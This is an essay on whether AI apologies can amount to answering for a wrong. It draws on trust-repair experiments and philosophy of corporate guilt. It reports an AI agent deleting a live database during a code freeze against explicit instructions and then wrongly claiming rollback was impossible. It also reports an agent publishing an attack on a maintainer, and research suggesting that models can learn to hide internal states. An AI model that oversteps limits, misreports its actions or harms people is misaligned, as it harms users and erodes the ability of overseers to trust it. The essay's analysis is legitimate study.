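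Sofroniew and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", meaning that these internal patterns make it behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They decline to infer that it feels anything, noting that a language model has no heartbeat or hormones and that the patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They found no sign of a lasting mood. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke, but the model may bring the sadness back only when it is relevant to the text. They also say that lasting activity may be the wrong thing to look for, because a language model can look back at any earlier part of the conversation.

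I would not read their caution as evidence that the model feels nothing, because their experiments weren't designed to settle that.

According to the study, penalising a model for expressing negative emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach it to hide them, which could make it more secretive in general. Developers who train a model to sound composed rather than grovel after a mistake might therefore also make it less open about the mistake.

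### What changes after the apology

Ruth mostly wants to know whether the program will delete her files again. An apology could affect its later behaviour in three ways.

A model bases each reply on what it and the user have already written in the conversation. If Ruth asks the program ten minutes later to free up more space, her complaint and its apology are still part of that text and may lead it to avoid her files, but this isn't guaranteed. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, some models nearly always cooperated in the round after an apology, while others often didn't.

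Once the conversation ends, the text has no further effect unless something saves it. Many programs can write notes and read them before the next task, so Ruth's could record, "Never delete the interview archive." But the model will treat this as one more instruction, and instructions don't always work. The program on Ruth's server had a clear one the first time. Lee found that instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference to how often it gave in.

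Retraining changes the model itself and so affects all its later conversations. Yao and colleagues' results show that it can make a model either more or less likely to back down. But the developers decide whether to retrain the model and what to train it on. They might do it because of Ruth's complaint, and they could do it even if the program had never apologised. If Colin behaves better next year because he was ashamed of what he did, his apology and his reform have the same source, whereas the program's apology may be unrelated to any later change in its behaviour.

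### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his company's live database.

The agent's apology was better than Colin's in some respects. According to SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025), the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and admitted that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show Lemkin all changes first. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also quotes it as saying "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". Smith wants an offender to say what he did, name the value he violated and accept blame, and the agent did all of this.

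But the agent was wrong about the damage. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him the database couldn't be rolled back because it had destroyed every version. He later found that the rollback worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known about the recovery options.

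A false apology can exaggerate the harm as well as play it down. The agent's apology exaggerated it, which made the agent sound more contrite, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. A person who was concerned for Lemkin would have looked for a way to recover the data before declaring it lost.

The word "panicked" is harder to judge. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a "panicked" vector was active in Sonnet 4.5 when an interface got stuck or data seemed contradictory, so a similar word from another model might correspond to something inside it. But Lemkin had only the agent's messages as evidence, and the agent may have written "I panicked" because that is what a person in a story would say after deleting a database.

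Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes an earlier apology email to Lemkin, which the agent wrote at his request and which he said contained lies or half-truths. He discovered that the database was gone after that email, on the ninth day of his trial. We can't tell from one case whether the apology made any difference, but it didn't prevent something worse.

Replit did more to make another deletion less likely. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune, the company separated its test databases from those in live use, improved its rollback system and began developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures wouldn't protect users of other companies' agents. A few days after reading about Lemkin, the software engineer Vanlightly came across a similar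 case in which Google's Gemini CLI had deleted the files of a user, Anurag Gupta.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent seems to have harmed someone's reputation and then apologised. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code run faster (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

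404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". He described the episode on his blog and called the post a hit piece. According to CoClaw, an unsigned website, an apology of some kind later appeared under the agent's name.

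Lemkin knew that his apology came from the agent, because he was talking to it. It is much less clear who wrote the apology to Shambaugh. 404 Media calls the author an "alleged AI agent", and notes that a social network for such agents turned out to include many humans pretending to be AI. The agent's operator might have written the apology or told the agent to write it. The agent might also have written it unprompted, as it apparently did the attack. If so, the change of tone doesn't show a change of attitude, because the same model can write equally well as an indignant blogger or a repentant one.

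Who wrote the apology affects whom Shambaugh should hold to it. If the operator wrote it, Shambaugh could ask the operator to make sure the agent never attacks anyone again. If the agent wrote it, he would need to know whether the agent keeps any record of it and whether anyone checks what the agent publishes. CoClaw reports that another commentator, Ryan Chibana, argued publicly that the operator should be accountable.

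Shambaugh soon had a second complaint, because the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters had used ChatGPT or something similar, which couldn't open his blog and invented plausible quotations instead. This time he knew whom to ask for a correction and an explanation. He asked Ars Technica, and it issued a brief statement admitting that AI had fabricated the quotations.

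## How people respond when a machine apologises

Ruth might read the program's three sentences and give it another chance, even if she doubts that it regrets anything. Researchers call an apology like this a form of trust repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines trust repair as action to restore trust after a real or apparent violation, and lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as common methods.

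Most of the experiments measure whether people trust the machine again, but Ruth might want two other things from an apology. She might want to feel acknowledged, which means believing that whoever wronged her understands what she lost. She might also want to be able to forgive and give up her resentment. People can have any of these without the others. If the developers took away the program's permission to delete files, Ruth could safely use it again without feeling that anyone had acknowledged her loss. She could also forgive Colin completely but keep him off her server because he is careless.

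### Following a robot that apologised

In an online simulation of an office, a robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or find their own way out, such as by a nearby exit with an ordinary sign. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, analysed the choices of 319 people. After the direct route, 71% followed the robot. After the detour, only 24% did if the robot didn't apologise or say anything else.

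Some people whom the robot had led on a detour saw a speech bubble that read "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." When this apology appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as they did after a direct route. A nearly identical apology shown on arrival at the meeting room made no significant difference to how often people followed it. A promise to be a better guide produced the same pattern.

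Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should save its apology until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. In their study, a promise made at that point worked significantly better than an earlier one, but the difference between late and early apologies could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.089). They also excluded people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. This could have made the messages look more effective than they were, because people who pay attention to what a robot tells them may be more willing to follow it anyway.

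In another experiment, an immediate apology helped restore trust. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, mostly students, play a game in which an artificial teammate failed to warn them about an enemy. Straight afterwards, the teammate expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, and it recovered more when the teammate also gave an explanation. Each group had only 14 to 18 people, so the study could have missed smaller recoveries in the groups that received no expression of regret.

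The conflict may be due to the studies' different settings. Kox's participants heard their teammate through headphones during a shared mission, while Robinette's read a speech bubble above a robot they had just met. Another possible reason is that people find it easier to say they trust a machine again than to follow it in a fire. This may matter less, because Robinette and colleagues had found in earlier work that people's choices and their stated trust agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.745.

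### Mistakes, broken promises and choices

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one player received a bonus, which they could use to score extra points or to freeze their opponent for 15 seconds.

Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then froze them in the next round. With half the participants, it said it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like a failure of competence. With the other half, it exclaimed "Yes! You're immobilized!", which suggested a failure of integrity. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button.

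| Echo's reaction | What it said after the round | Froze Echo at the first chance | Trust in Echo (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% | 3.5 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% | 2.7 |
| Gloating | Apology | 30% | 2.9 |
| Gloating | Denial | 60% | 3.2 |

The last trust figure is a calculation from the other averages that Sebo and colleagues report.

In the next round, 22% of participants who had heard an apology froze Echo, compared with 44% of those who had heard a denial. Participants rated their trust in Echo after the whole game, and an apology raised trust only if Echo had seemed to make a mistake. If Echo had gloated, trust was slightly lower after an apology than after a denial, though not significantly so. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate reaction and that the ratings were more considered.

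An apology for a deliberate wrong also confirms that it was a wrong. When Echo gloated and then apologised, it admitted making a promise and breaking it. Participants who heard this agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them (6.5 out of 7) than those who heard it gloat and then deny everything (5.1). If trust falls after an honest confession, it may be because people have learned what the machine really did.

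Sebo and colleagues compare their ratings with a 2004 study by Kim and others, in which participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. If he was accused of not knowing the tax rules, participants trusted him more when he apologised than when he denied it, but if he was accused of doing it on purpose, they trusted him more when he denied it. The usual explanation is that people think they can learn more about someone's character from one dishonest act than about his ability from one mistake. But Kim's participants couldn't check the accountant's story, whereas Echo's opponents had just seen what it did. Kim also found that a denial backfired if it later turned out to be a lie.

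The program deleted Ruth's archive because it gave disk space more weight than her instruction. This doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the program neither deleted the archive by accident nor gloated about it. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested a closer case. Participants on a simulated military mission followed a partner meant to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

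Participants' views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when it explained that it had made an error, but only their view of its ability recovered when it explained that it had made a choice. This seems reasonable, because better sensors could fix a failure to detect a threat, but a partner that puts speed ahead of your safety will probably do so again. Similarly, if the program told Ruth that it had preferred free space to her recordings, she might conclude that it was working properly and that its priorities were the problem.

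Studies may conflict partly because researchers mean different things by trust. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust, while failures of competence affected trust in a robot's performance. A questionnaire that covers only performance could therefore miss much of the harm done by a broken promise. The study also found that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, after both kinds of failure.

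### Repeated failures

The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After the third mistake, none of these fully restored people's belief that it was trustworthy.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that there may not have been enough time to repair trust before the next mistake. That could be part of the explanation, but people may also have sensibly concluded that the robot's apologies didn't predict better work, since it had apologised twice and then made a third mistake.

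*Robot Broken Promise?* reports an online study of repeated failures in which a robot's words didn't match its other signals. People trusted the robot less when it broke a promise than when it only gave a general apology. Harland and colleagues found that research on machine apologies hadn't tested whether it matters if a machine keeps its word, and this study comes close to doing so. If a developer can't guarantee that a machine's behaviour will change, a plain apology is probably safer and more honest than a promise.

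Esterwood and Robert later combined the results of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at trust repair with no attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Effects can be larger than this average in particular conditions, such as a late apology during a fire alarm, but the average is a good reason not to expect the most striking results from single experiments to hold generally.

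### What people want a chatbot to say

The wording of a chatbot's apology varies with the conversation, so developers have more choice about what it conveys. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice noticed. Participants then chose between two apologies, which could be rote (just "I'm sorry"), explanatory (adding the cause of the mistake) or empathic (mentioning how the mistake might have affected Alice). The chatbot corrected the mistake in the same way after every apology.

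Participants generally preferred explanations, especially when the chatbot had got the time of a restaurant booking wrong. In another conversation, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have told a boy the same thing. But here participants preferred an apology that recognised how biased advice can limit people's choices, and some thought that blaming stereotypes in the training data sounded like an excuse. When the chatbot had invented a citation, participants had no clear preference.

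These results may help developers choose between messages, but they don't show that any of the apologies restored trust. Participants had to pick one of two apologies, so they couldn't say they would have preferred the correction alone. The researchers also wrote all the apologies, and Alice thanked the chatbot every time.

The participants mostly didn't think the chatbot was responsible. When asked how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. In their comments, 39% described chatbots as programs that can't really act, and 31% said the humans behind them were in control. So a person can prefer a considerate apology from a chatbot without believing that the chatbot is answerable for anything.

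### Feeling acknowledged and forgiving

An apology can improve how people feel about a machine more than it improves their opinion of its work. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that measured people's trust before and after a robot's scripted failure, and again after the robot apologised. The apology improved how they felt about the interaction, but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable and capable. Kox and colleagues mention an earlier study by Tzeng in which brief apologies from a computer program made people feel better about using it and think it more sensitive to their emotions, but didn't change their overall assessment of it.

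A machine's apology may make someone feel better without making them feel acknowledged. Ruth would probably prefer "I am sorry" to an error code even if she didn't believe anything had noticed her loss.

Beliefs of this kind seem to affect how well an apology works. In an online warehouse game, people worked with a robot that fetched the wrong box three times. Beforehand, they rated how capable the robot was of having feelings, and how capable it was of planning and self-control. Apologies repaired trust better among people who had given it higher ratings for feelings. Promises didn't show the same clear pattern, and the ratings for planning and self-control made no detectable difference. People who gave higher ratings for feelings may have taken the apology as a sign of what the robot felt, as people usually do with one another.

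Ashktorab and colleagues found that the less agency people attributed to chatbots, the more likely they were to choose the empathic apology. This may look like the opposite result, but their measure of agency combined several abilities, including memory, planning and understanding how others feel. They also asked which apology people preferred, not whether it changed their trust. Someone may like a warm message and still give it no weight when deciding whether to rely on the chatbot.

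Evidence of forgiveness is harder to find in this research. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, researchers believe apologies repair trust by encouraging forgiveness. An experiment that measures only trust can't confirm this, because people might trust a machine again for other reasons, such as taking the apology as a sign that it has detected the fault.

Sebo's game comes closer, because participants had a chance to retaliate. One explained, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me", which sounds like resentment. Retaliating also meant giving up points, since freezing Echo brought participants about 58 points on average and the other bonus about 90. But most participants, whether or not they froze Echo, said strategy had influenced them. Some of those who left Echo alone may have forgiven it, but others probably never resented it.

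Resentment may also have been rare among Ashktorab's participants. They rated how angry each mistake would make them and whether they would stop using the chatbot, and the combined average was below the midpoint of the scale for all three mistakes. Someone who is barely annoyed by a wrong booking time has little to forgive. Ruth has lost six years of work, so it is doubtful how far these results apply to her.

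Kox, Hennekens and colleagues directly compared a virtual human partner with a robot that gave the same explanation, and found no difference in how trustworthy the two seemed to participants. However, seeing a partner as trustworthy is not the same as forgiving it, and the message was an explanation of what had gone wrong.

A direct test of forgiveness would need people who had suffered the same real loss and received the same apology, half believing it came from a colleague and half believing it came from an AI system. Researchers would then have to ask participants separately whether they would rely on the wrongdoer again, whether they felt acknowledged, and whether they were still resentful.

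Even then, resentment could fall for different reasons. Ruth might stop being angry with Colin because he has disowned what he did, but stop being angry with the program because she has decided that it is only software and anger is pointless. In the second case, she would have adopted what Strawson called the objective attitude. A questionnaire might record this as forgiveness, even though she would no longer be treating the program as something that could be forgiven.

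### More trust than a machine merits

If people trust a machine again after it apologises, this doesn't show that the machine meant the apology. Robinette, Sebo and Kox all planned the failures in their experiments and scripted what the machine would say about them. In the 2021 experiment by Kox and colleagues, an experimenter in the next room was controlling the machine teammate.

An apology can also restore trust without giving people any reason to think the machine will do better. In Robinette's simulation, an apology for the slow walk to the meeting room gave people no evidence that the robot knew the way out. The message "This exit is closer" also persuaded significantly more people to follow the robot. The exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants didn't check.

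In a similar exchange from one of Ashktorab's conversations, Alice tells the chatbot that the article it recommended doesn't exist. In the explanatory version, the chatbot apologises, says that it produces responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, and recommends another article in the same message. Alice replies that this sounds right and thanks it.

But the explanation gives people a good reason to check the second article. About 7% of people who rejected an explanatory apology gave as a reason that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. Ashktorab and colleagues list this as a weakness, which it is if the aim is to write apologies that people like, but it may be an advantage if the aim is for people to trust a chatbot only as much as they should.

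Misplaced trust can do a lot of harm even if the machine gets no worse. Suppose 2 in every 100 of the program's clean-ups would delete something valuable, and Ruth catches nine out of ten of these by reading the list of files first. Over 1,000 clean-ups, she would catch 18 of the 20 harmful ones and miss 2. If a moving apology persuades her to stop reading the list, all 20 will go ahead, and she will lose something valuable ten times as often.

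Developers could instead give people a way to check. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that robots show evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a measure of their confidence, and automatically ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. After deleting Ruth's archive, the program could send her a full list of what it had removed and wait for her approval before deleting anything else. She could then decide how much to rely on it without judging whether it was sorry.

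## Whether something that works like guilt is enough

A list of deleted files can help Ruth decide how far to rely on the program, but not whether it has answered for deleting her archive. If answering for a wrong requires guilt, a machine is most likely to meet that requirement through functional guilt, a state that works as guilt does whether or not the agent feels anything. Philosophers have made the fullest case for functional guilt in writing about companies. Companies pollute rivers, apologise and pay compensation, yet few people think a company can feel bad about anything.

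### How a company could be guilty

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that if a company can be an agent at all, it can also have something close enough to guilt to be a full moral agent. In outline:

1. A full moral agent needs whatever guilt contributes to moral agency in people.
2. Guilt contributes a kind of motivation and a kind of attention. How it feels matters only because, in people, the feeling helps to provide these.
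3. A company's commitments and procedures can provide the same motivation and attention.
4. So a company can do what guilt requires of a moral agent without feeling anything.

LeBar (2019) explains that people who argue that a company can be morally responsible have to show that the company itself has the relevant properties, and not just the people who work for it. Shoemaker describes a puzzle from Christian List and Philip Pettit that shows how a company can differ from its members in this way. In the puzzle, three directors agree that their company is responsible for polluting a river only if its factory caused the pollution, the harm was serious, and the company could have prevented it.

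| | Factory caused it | Serious harm | Preventable | Company responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes only on the last question, its answer contradicts its majority views on the other three. If it votes on the first three and draws the conclusion that follows, the company holds itself responsible even though every director thinks it isn't. Pettit argues that organisations are under pressure to use the second method because they have to keep their decisions consistent over the years.

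Björnsson and Hess start from the ordinary fact that directors often reason from their company's aims instead of their own. A director who loves rivers may still vote for a dirtier process because the company ranks profit above clean rivers. They conclude that such aims belong to the company, even though people carry them out.

They then list what usually goes with guilt. A guilty person believes he is to blame for something bad because he showed ill will or too little regard. He dwells on it, and feels sad and perhaps angry with himself. He is ready to put up with harsh treatment, compensate the victim and change his ways. He does at least some of this because he was at fault, without first working out that it will benefit him.

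This last part may seem the hardest for a company. The philosopher Paul Russell compared people without moral feelings to people who can't feel fear. Such a person may know that a fire is dangerous, but the danger doesn't grip his attention or make him run. Björnsson and Hess accept that a moral agent may need something that does for wrongs what fear does for danger, and they try to show that a company can have it.

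Their example is Acme, an invented chemicals manufacturer. A rival, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers involved, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and starts the long cleanup. Some employees become more careful without meaning to change anything, and their colleagues encourage this until it is normal at Acme. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

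Acme apologises and pays because it is committed to doing so whenever it is responsible for harm, even at some cost. Björnsson and Hess admit that a company may have adopted such a commitment to protect its image. But human guilt may also have evolved because it benefited those who felt it, and that doesn't make a guilty person's apology strategic. They think what matters is what prompts the apology now. Acme can use promotions, penalties and policies to keep its attention on wrongs, just as it uses them to stay focused on profit.

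This is a good answer in principle, but the Acme story is a poor test of it. Acme acts after a public outcry, when a company that cared only about its reputation would do much the same. The evidence would be stronger if Acme found in its old records that it had once poisoned a different river, which nobody outside the company suspected, and told the people who lived there.

### Whether guilt has to be felt

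Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* sets out the opposing argument. Sepinwall argues that it makes no sense to blame corporations, because we can blame only those who experience guilt, and guilt requires feelings, which corporations don't have. She allows that a corporation may be a moral agent but thinks it can't be blameworthy without the capacity to feel guilt.

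Björnsson and Hess can agree that guilt, strictly speaking, is a feeling, because they claim only that companies can have the aspects of guilt that moral agency requires. So they dispute Sepinwall's first step, and they challenge their critics to say what the feeling adds once a company has the right motivation and attention.

Shoemaker starts from forgiveness, citing psychological research in which sincere remorse predicts forgiveness much better than anything else the wrongdoer does. He understands remorse as a painful acknowledgement of what one did, as the victim experienced it. An apology or a payment is a sign of remorse, and people usually take back their forgiveness if they learn there was none. If Colin sees the loss of the archive as Ruth does, he gives her something she wanted for its own sake. Shoemaker thinks no procedure could substitute for that.

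Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, agrees that anger aims to make the wrongdoer feel something of what the victim felt. Companies can't feel this because they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be a company. He concludes that they aren't accountable, though he accepts that they can have bad characters and make bad judgements.

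Baddorf also argues that the functions Björnsson and Hess describe are not specifically moral. He imagines a gym teacher who shames pupils for playing badly. Their embarrassment makes them notice their mistakes, apologise to their teammates and try harder, but they have done nothing immoral. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Björnsson and Hess's list begins with the belief that one is to blame for ill will or a lack of regard, and a pupil who drops a catch needn't believe this.

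The claim about shared feeling is harder to answer, but it can't be very strict. Colin has never spent six years on anything, so he can't know quite how Ruth feels. An older colleague who once lost all his fieldwork in a flood could come much closer, but that doesn't make Colin less accountable than the colleague would have been. Baddorf requires only some degree of shared feeling, which rules out a company but not Colin.

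Shoemaker also has an argument about sincerity. Björnsson put a case to him in which the oil company BP responds to an angry letter about the Deepwater Horizon spill. BP shows that it understands the outrage, investigates with independent experts, meets regularly to consider what it should have done differently, and does all this for reasons that don't seem strategic. Shoemaker replies that if he began to doubt BP's sincerity, no further fact could settle whether it was really sorry, because BP has no feelings.

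But there often is something more to find out. A journalist might obtain minutes in which the directors agree to end the clean-up as soon as the newspapers lose interest, or minutes in which they vote to carry on after their lawyers have told them they could stop. The public would learn a lot from either about whether BP meant its apology. This example fits the view, defended in *Corporate Sincerity*, that a company is sincere if the attitudes it claims to have actually guide what it says and does. The view leaves out Shoemaker's painful acknowledgement, but it shows that a company without feelings can still be sincere or insincere.

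Shoemaker concedes that blame may demand sincerity, and that painful remorse may be just the way humans show it. If so, a company could set up a response that its own wrongdoing would trigger automatically, at a cost too high to count as an ordinary business expense. For example, its charter might require it to give a tenth of the year's profits to anyone it had harmed. Shoemaker thinks this might make companies accountable to some extent.

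It matters who makes the rule that triggers a guilt-like response. A board that writes such a rule into its company's charter has bound the company, but a program that loses disk space under a rule its developers wrote has not bound itself.

Björnsson and Hess also discuss the worry that indignant people want a wrongdoer to suffer. They reply first that a moral agent does not have to be able to feel pain. Their second reply is that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own habits, and that this unwanted disruption can satisfy indignation as well as pain can. This reply is much weaker, because the people most disrupted may be blameless staff who have to learn new procedures. Also, if wrongdoers deserve guilt partly because it hurts, as Carlsson holds, a disruption that hurts nobody cannot replace it.

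One could also reply to Baddorf by claiming that companies are conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* mentions the possible link between consciousness and accountability as one reason to defend this idea. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) tentatively argues against it using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a single whole.

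### From companies to machines

Björnsson and Hess mention AI only at the end, where they ask when machines that take in information, make decisions and learn will become moral agents. "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. List tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents. He discusses consciousness when he considers what people might owe to machines. If AI systems became conscious, he suggests, there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, but he regards this as very hypothetical for now.

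According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its developers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. The article objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties. If so, building an AI with functional guilt may be hard too, because a program has to recognise wrongs reliably to respond to its own.

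Companies also differ from AI systems in that they contain people who can feel guilt. Acme doesn't need any of its employees to feel guilty about the river. But Björnsson and Hess suggest that it could hire people with an especially good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, and give them more authority. Those people presumably gained this understanding partly by feeling guilty and facing other people's anger. If a fisherman describes the dead river at a public meeting, one of them can be moved and tell the board that its compensation plan misses the point.

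Acme's case suggests that a company can respond to a wrong when none of its members feels guilty about it. It doesn't show that an organisation could do this if none of its members had ever felt guilty about anything. Suppose Acme replaced its whole staff with AI agents and kept every policy. It might still pay the fisherman the right amount, but we can't tell from the original case whether it would notice that he found the offer insulting. Björnsson and Hess agree with Russell that a company's guilt will normally be deeper if its members share it.

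A language model also has some connection to human guilt, because it learned from the writing of people who had felt guilty. Researchers have found patterns inside one model that represent the idea of guilt. So the model, like a company, draws on other people's moral experience. But a company can ask a living person about a new kind of case, while the model has to work from what people wrote about other cases unless someone is there to correct it.

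The two kinds of agent are often combined. Ruth's program belongs to a company whose staff can change it. At the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) conference, David Storrs-Fox spoke about whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. If it can, the program might be part of a guilty party without being guilty itself, much like Acme's purchasing department.

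AI systems and companies also change in different ways. Björnsson and Hess want a responsible agent's commitments to come from processes that don't bypass its own ability to reflect. When Acme's board changes Acme's priorities, it reasons from the commitments Acme already has. If the developers respond to Ruth's complaint by retraining the program to treat interview recordings as precious, the program may then protect them very well, but the developers won't have needed to persuade it of anything.

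Parents also give their children values before the children can reflect on them, but the children can later examine those values and reject some. A program might need a similar opportunity before its concern for Ruth's work counted as its own.

Even on the critics' view, Ruth could still protest to the program. Shoemaker thinks companies can meet the demands of protest, because these require only decisions and actions. By the same reasoning, Ruth could ask the program why it ranked disk space above her instruction, tell it that this was a bad judgement, and demand that it decide differently, without asking it to feel anything. If the program can weigh reasons and revise its decisions, this would be a limited way of holding it responsible.

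### A being that repents and feels nothing

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that an agent without feelings can be a moral agent. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise to them, all without empathy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in only some of what they do.

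Véliz argues that an agent must have experienced pain to understand what it means to inflict it. She also thinks that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. In her view, an algorithm's values are at most items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it has no wish to relieve them and no idea what an ache is like. She adds that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons.

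Language models have made this last claim harder to defend. Ruth could tell one that some of the people she interviewed have since died, and it might change its plan. Véliz could reply that what Ruth said is just another input. But then her case depends mostly on whether the machine feels, rather than on how it responds to argument.

We can test that with Colin's zombie double, who never feels anything. The double deletes the archive to free up disk space. That night he lies awake, and in the morning he tells Ruth before she notices. He can hardly look at her. He spends his weekends for a year working on the recovery, and when the head of the group later tells him to wipe another colleague's data, he refuses and argues with her.

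Unlike the robot with the shopping, the double disobeys an instruction, gives up aims of his own, and responds to Ruth's loss in ways nobody planned. If he still isn't a moral agent, it must be because he has no feelings. The robot example doesn't show that a lack of feelings is enough to rule out moral agency, because the robot lacks so much else.

Véliz's point about pain also applies to only part of what Colin did. It isn't clear that understanding a broken promise, or the loss of someone's work, requires having felt pain. Even people born unable to feel physical pain can understand why they shouldn't break someone's arm. Véliz could answer that they can rely on other feelings, such as fear and grief. That seems right, but the argument would then have to rest on having feelings in general rather than on having had the experience one inflicts.

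If Ruth found out what the double was, she would probably be shaken, because she had taken some comfort from distress he never felt. So Shoemaker is right that she wanted something she never received. But she would have little reason to complain about how he had treated her since that night, and it would be strange for her to demand another confession or shut him out of her files again. He seems to have done nearly everything that answering for a wrong involves, except share her pain.

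Baddorf would resist even this, because he thinks a zombie has no mind and so can't really accept that it was wrong. Other philosophers doubt that zombies are possible, because they think an exact physical double of Colin would also feel what he feels. If so, the double would have ordinary guilt, and we couldn't use the case to learn whether functional guilt is enough.

Neither view settles the question for the program, which is nothing like a duplicate of Colin. We may be inclined to accept the double's repentance because he has all of Colin's habits and dispositions, but so far Ruth has only three sentences from the program.

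### What functional guilt would require

To have functional guilt in a demanding sense, the program should meet at least four requirements, each of which is easy to imitate superficially. It wouldn't have to lie awake or avoid Ruth's eyes.

| Requirement | What the program would do | A cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wrongs as wrongs | Treat deleting files against their owner's wishes differently from deleting them with permission | Reacting to complaints, or to any large loss |
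| Lasting change | Take more care with other people's work in later tasks, including kinds nobody has mentioned | Protecting one folder |
| Unprompted repair | Tell Ruth before she notices, and start looking for copies | Offering to help once she is angry |
| Priority over other aims | Give up disk space or delay its task to put things right, even when nobody is checking | Making amends only when they are free |

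Researchers could test the first requirement by running the same deletion twice and changing only whether Ruth had agreed to it. If the program apologised just as much both times, it would be responding to the loss or to her tone. The ethical adaptor would do badly on this test, because it measured unexpected damage and could not determine whether the damage wronged anyone.

The fourth requirement shouldn't be too strong. The agent has to give repair serious weight against its other aims, but it doesn't have to put repair first every time. A surgeon who has insulted a nurse, for example, ought to finish the operation before she apologises.

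Björnsson and Hess insist that the structures behind behaviour matter too, so good behaviour on all four tests would not be quite enough. A programmer could pass the tests by writing four separate rules, one for each row of the table. In a person who feels guilty, recognising that he has wronged someone leads him both to make repairs and to be more careful next time. The program should have some state that similarly connects repair and care, so that if researchers suppressed it, both would decline.

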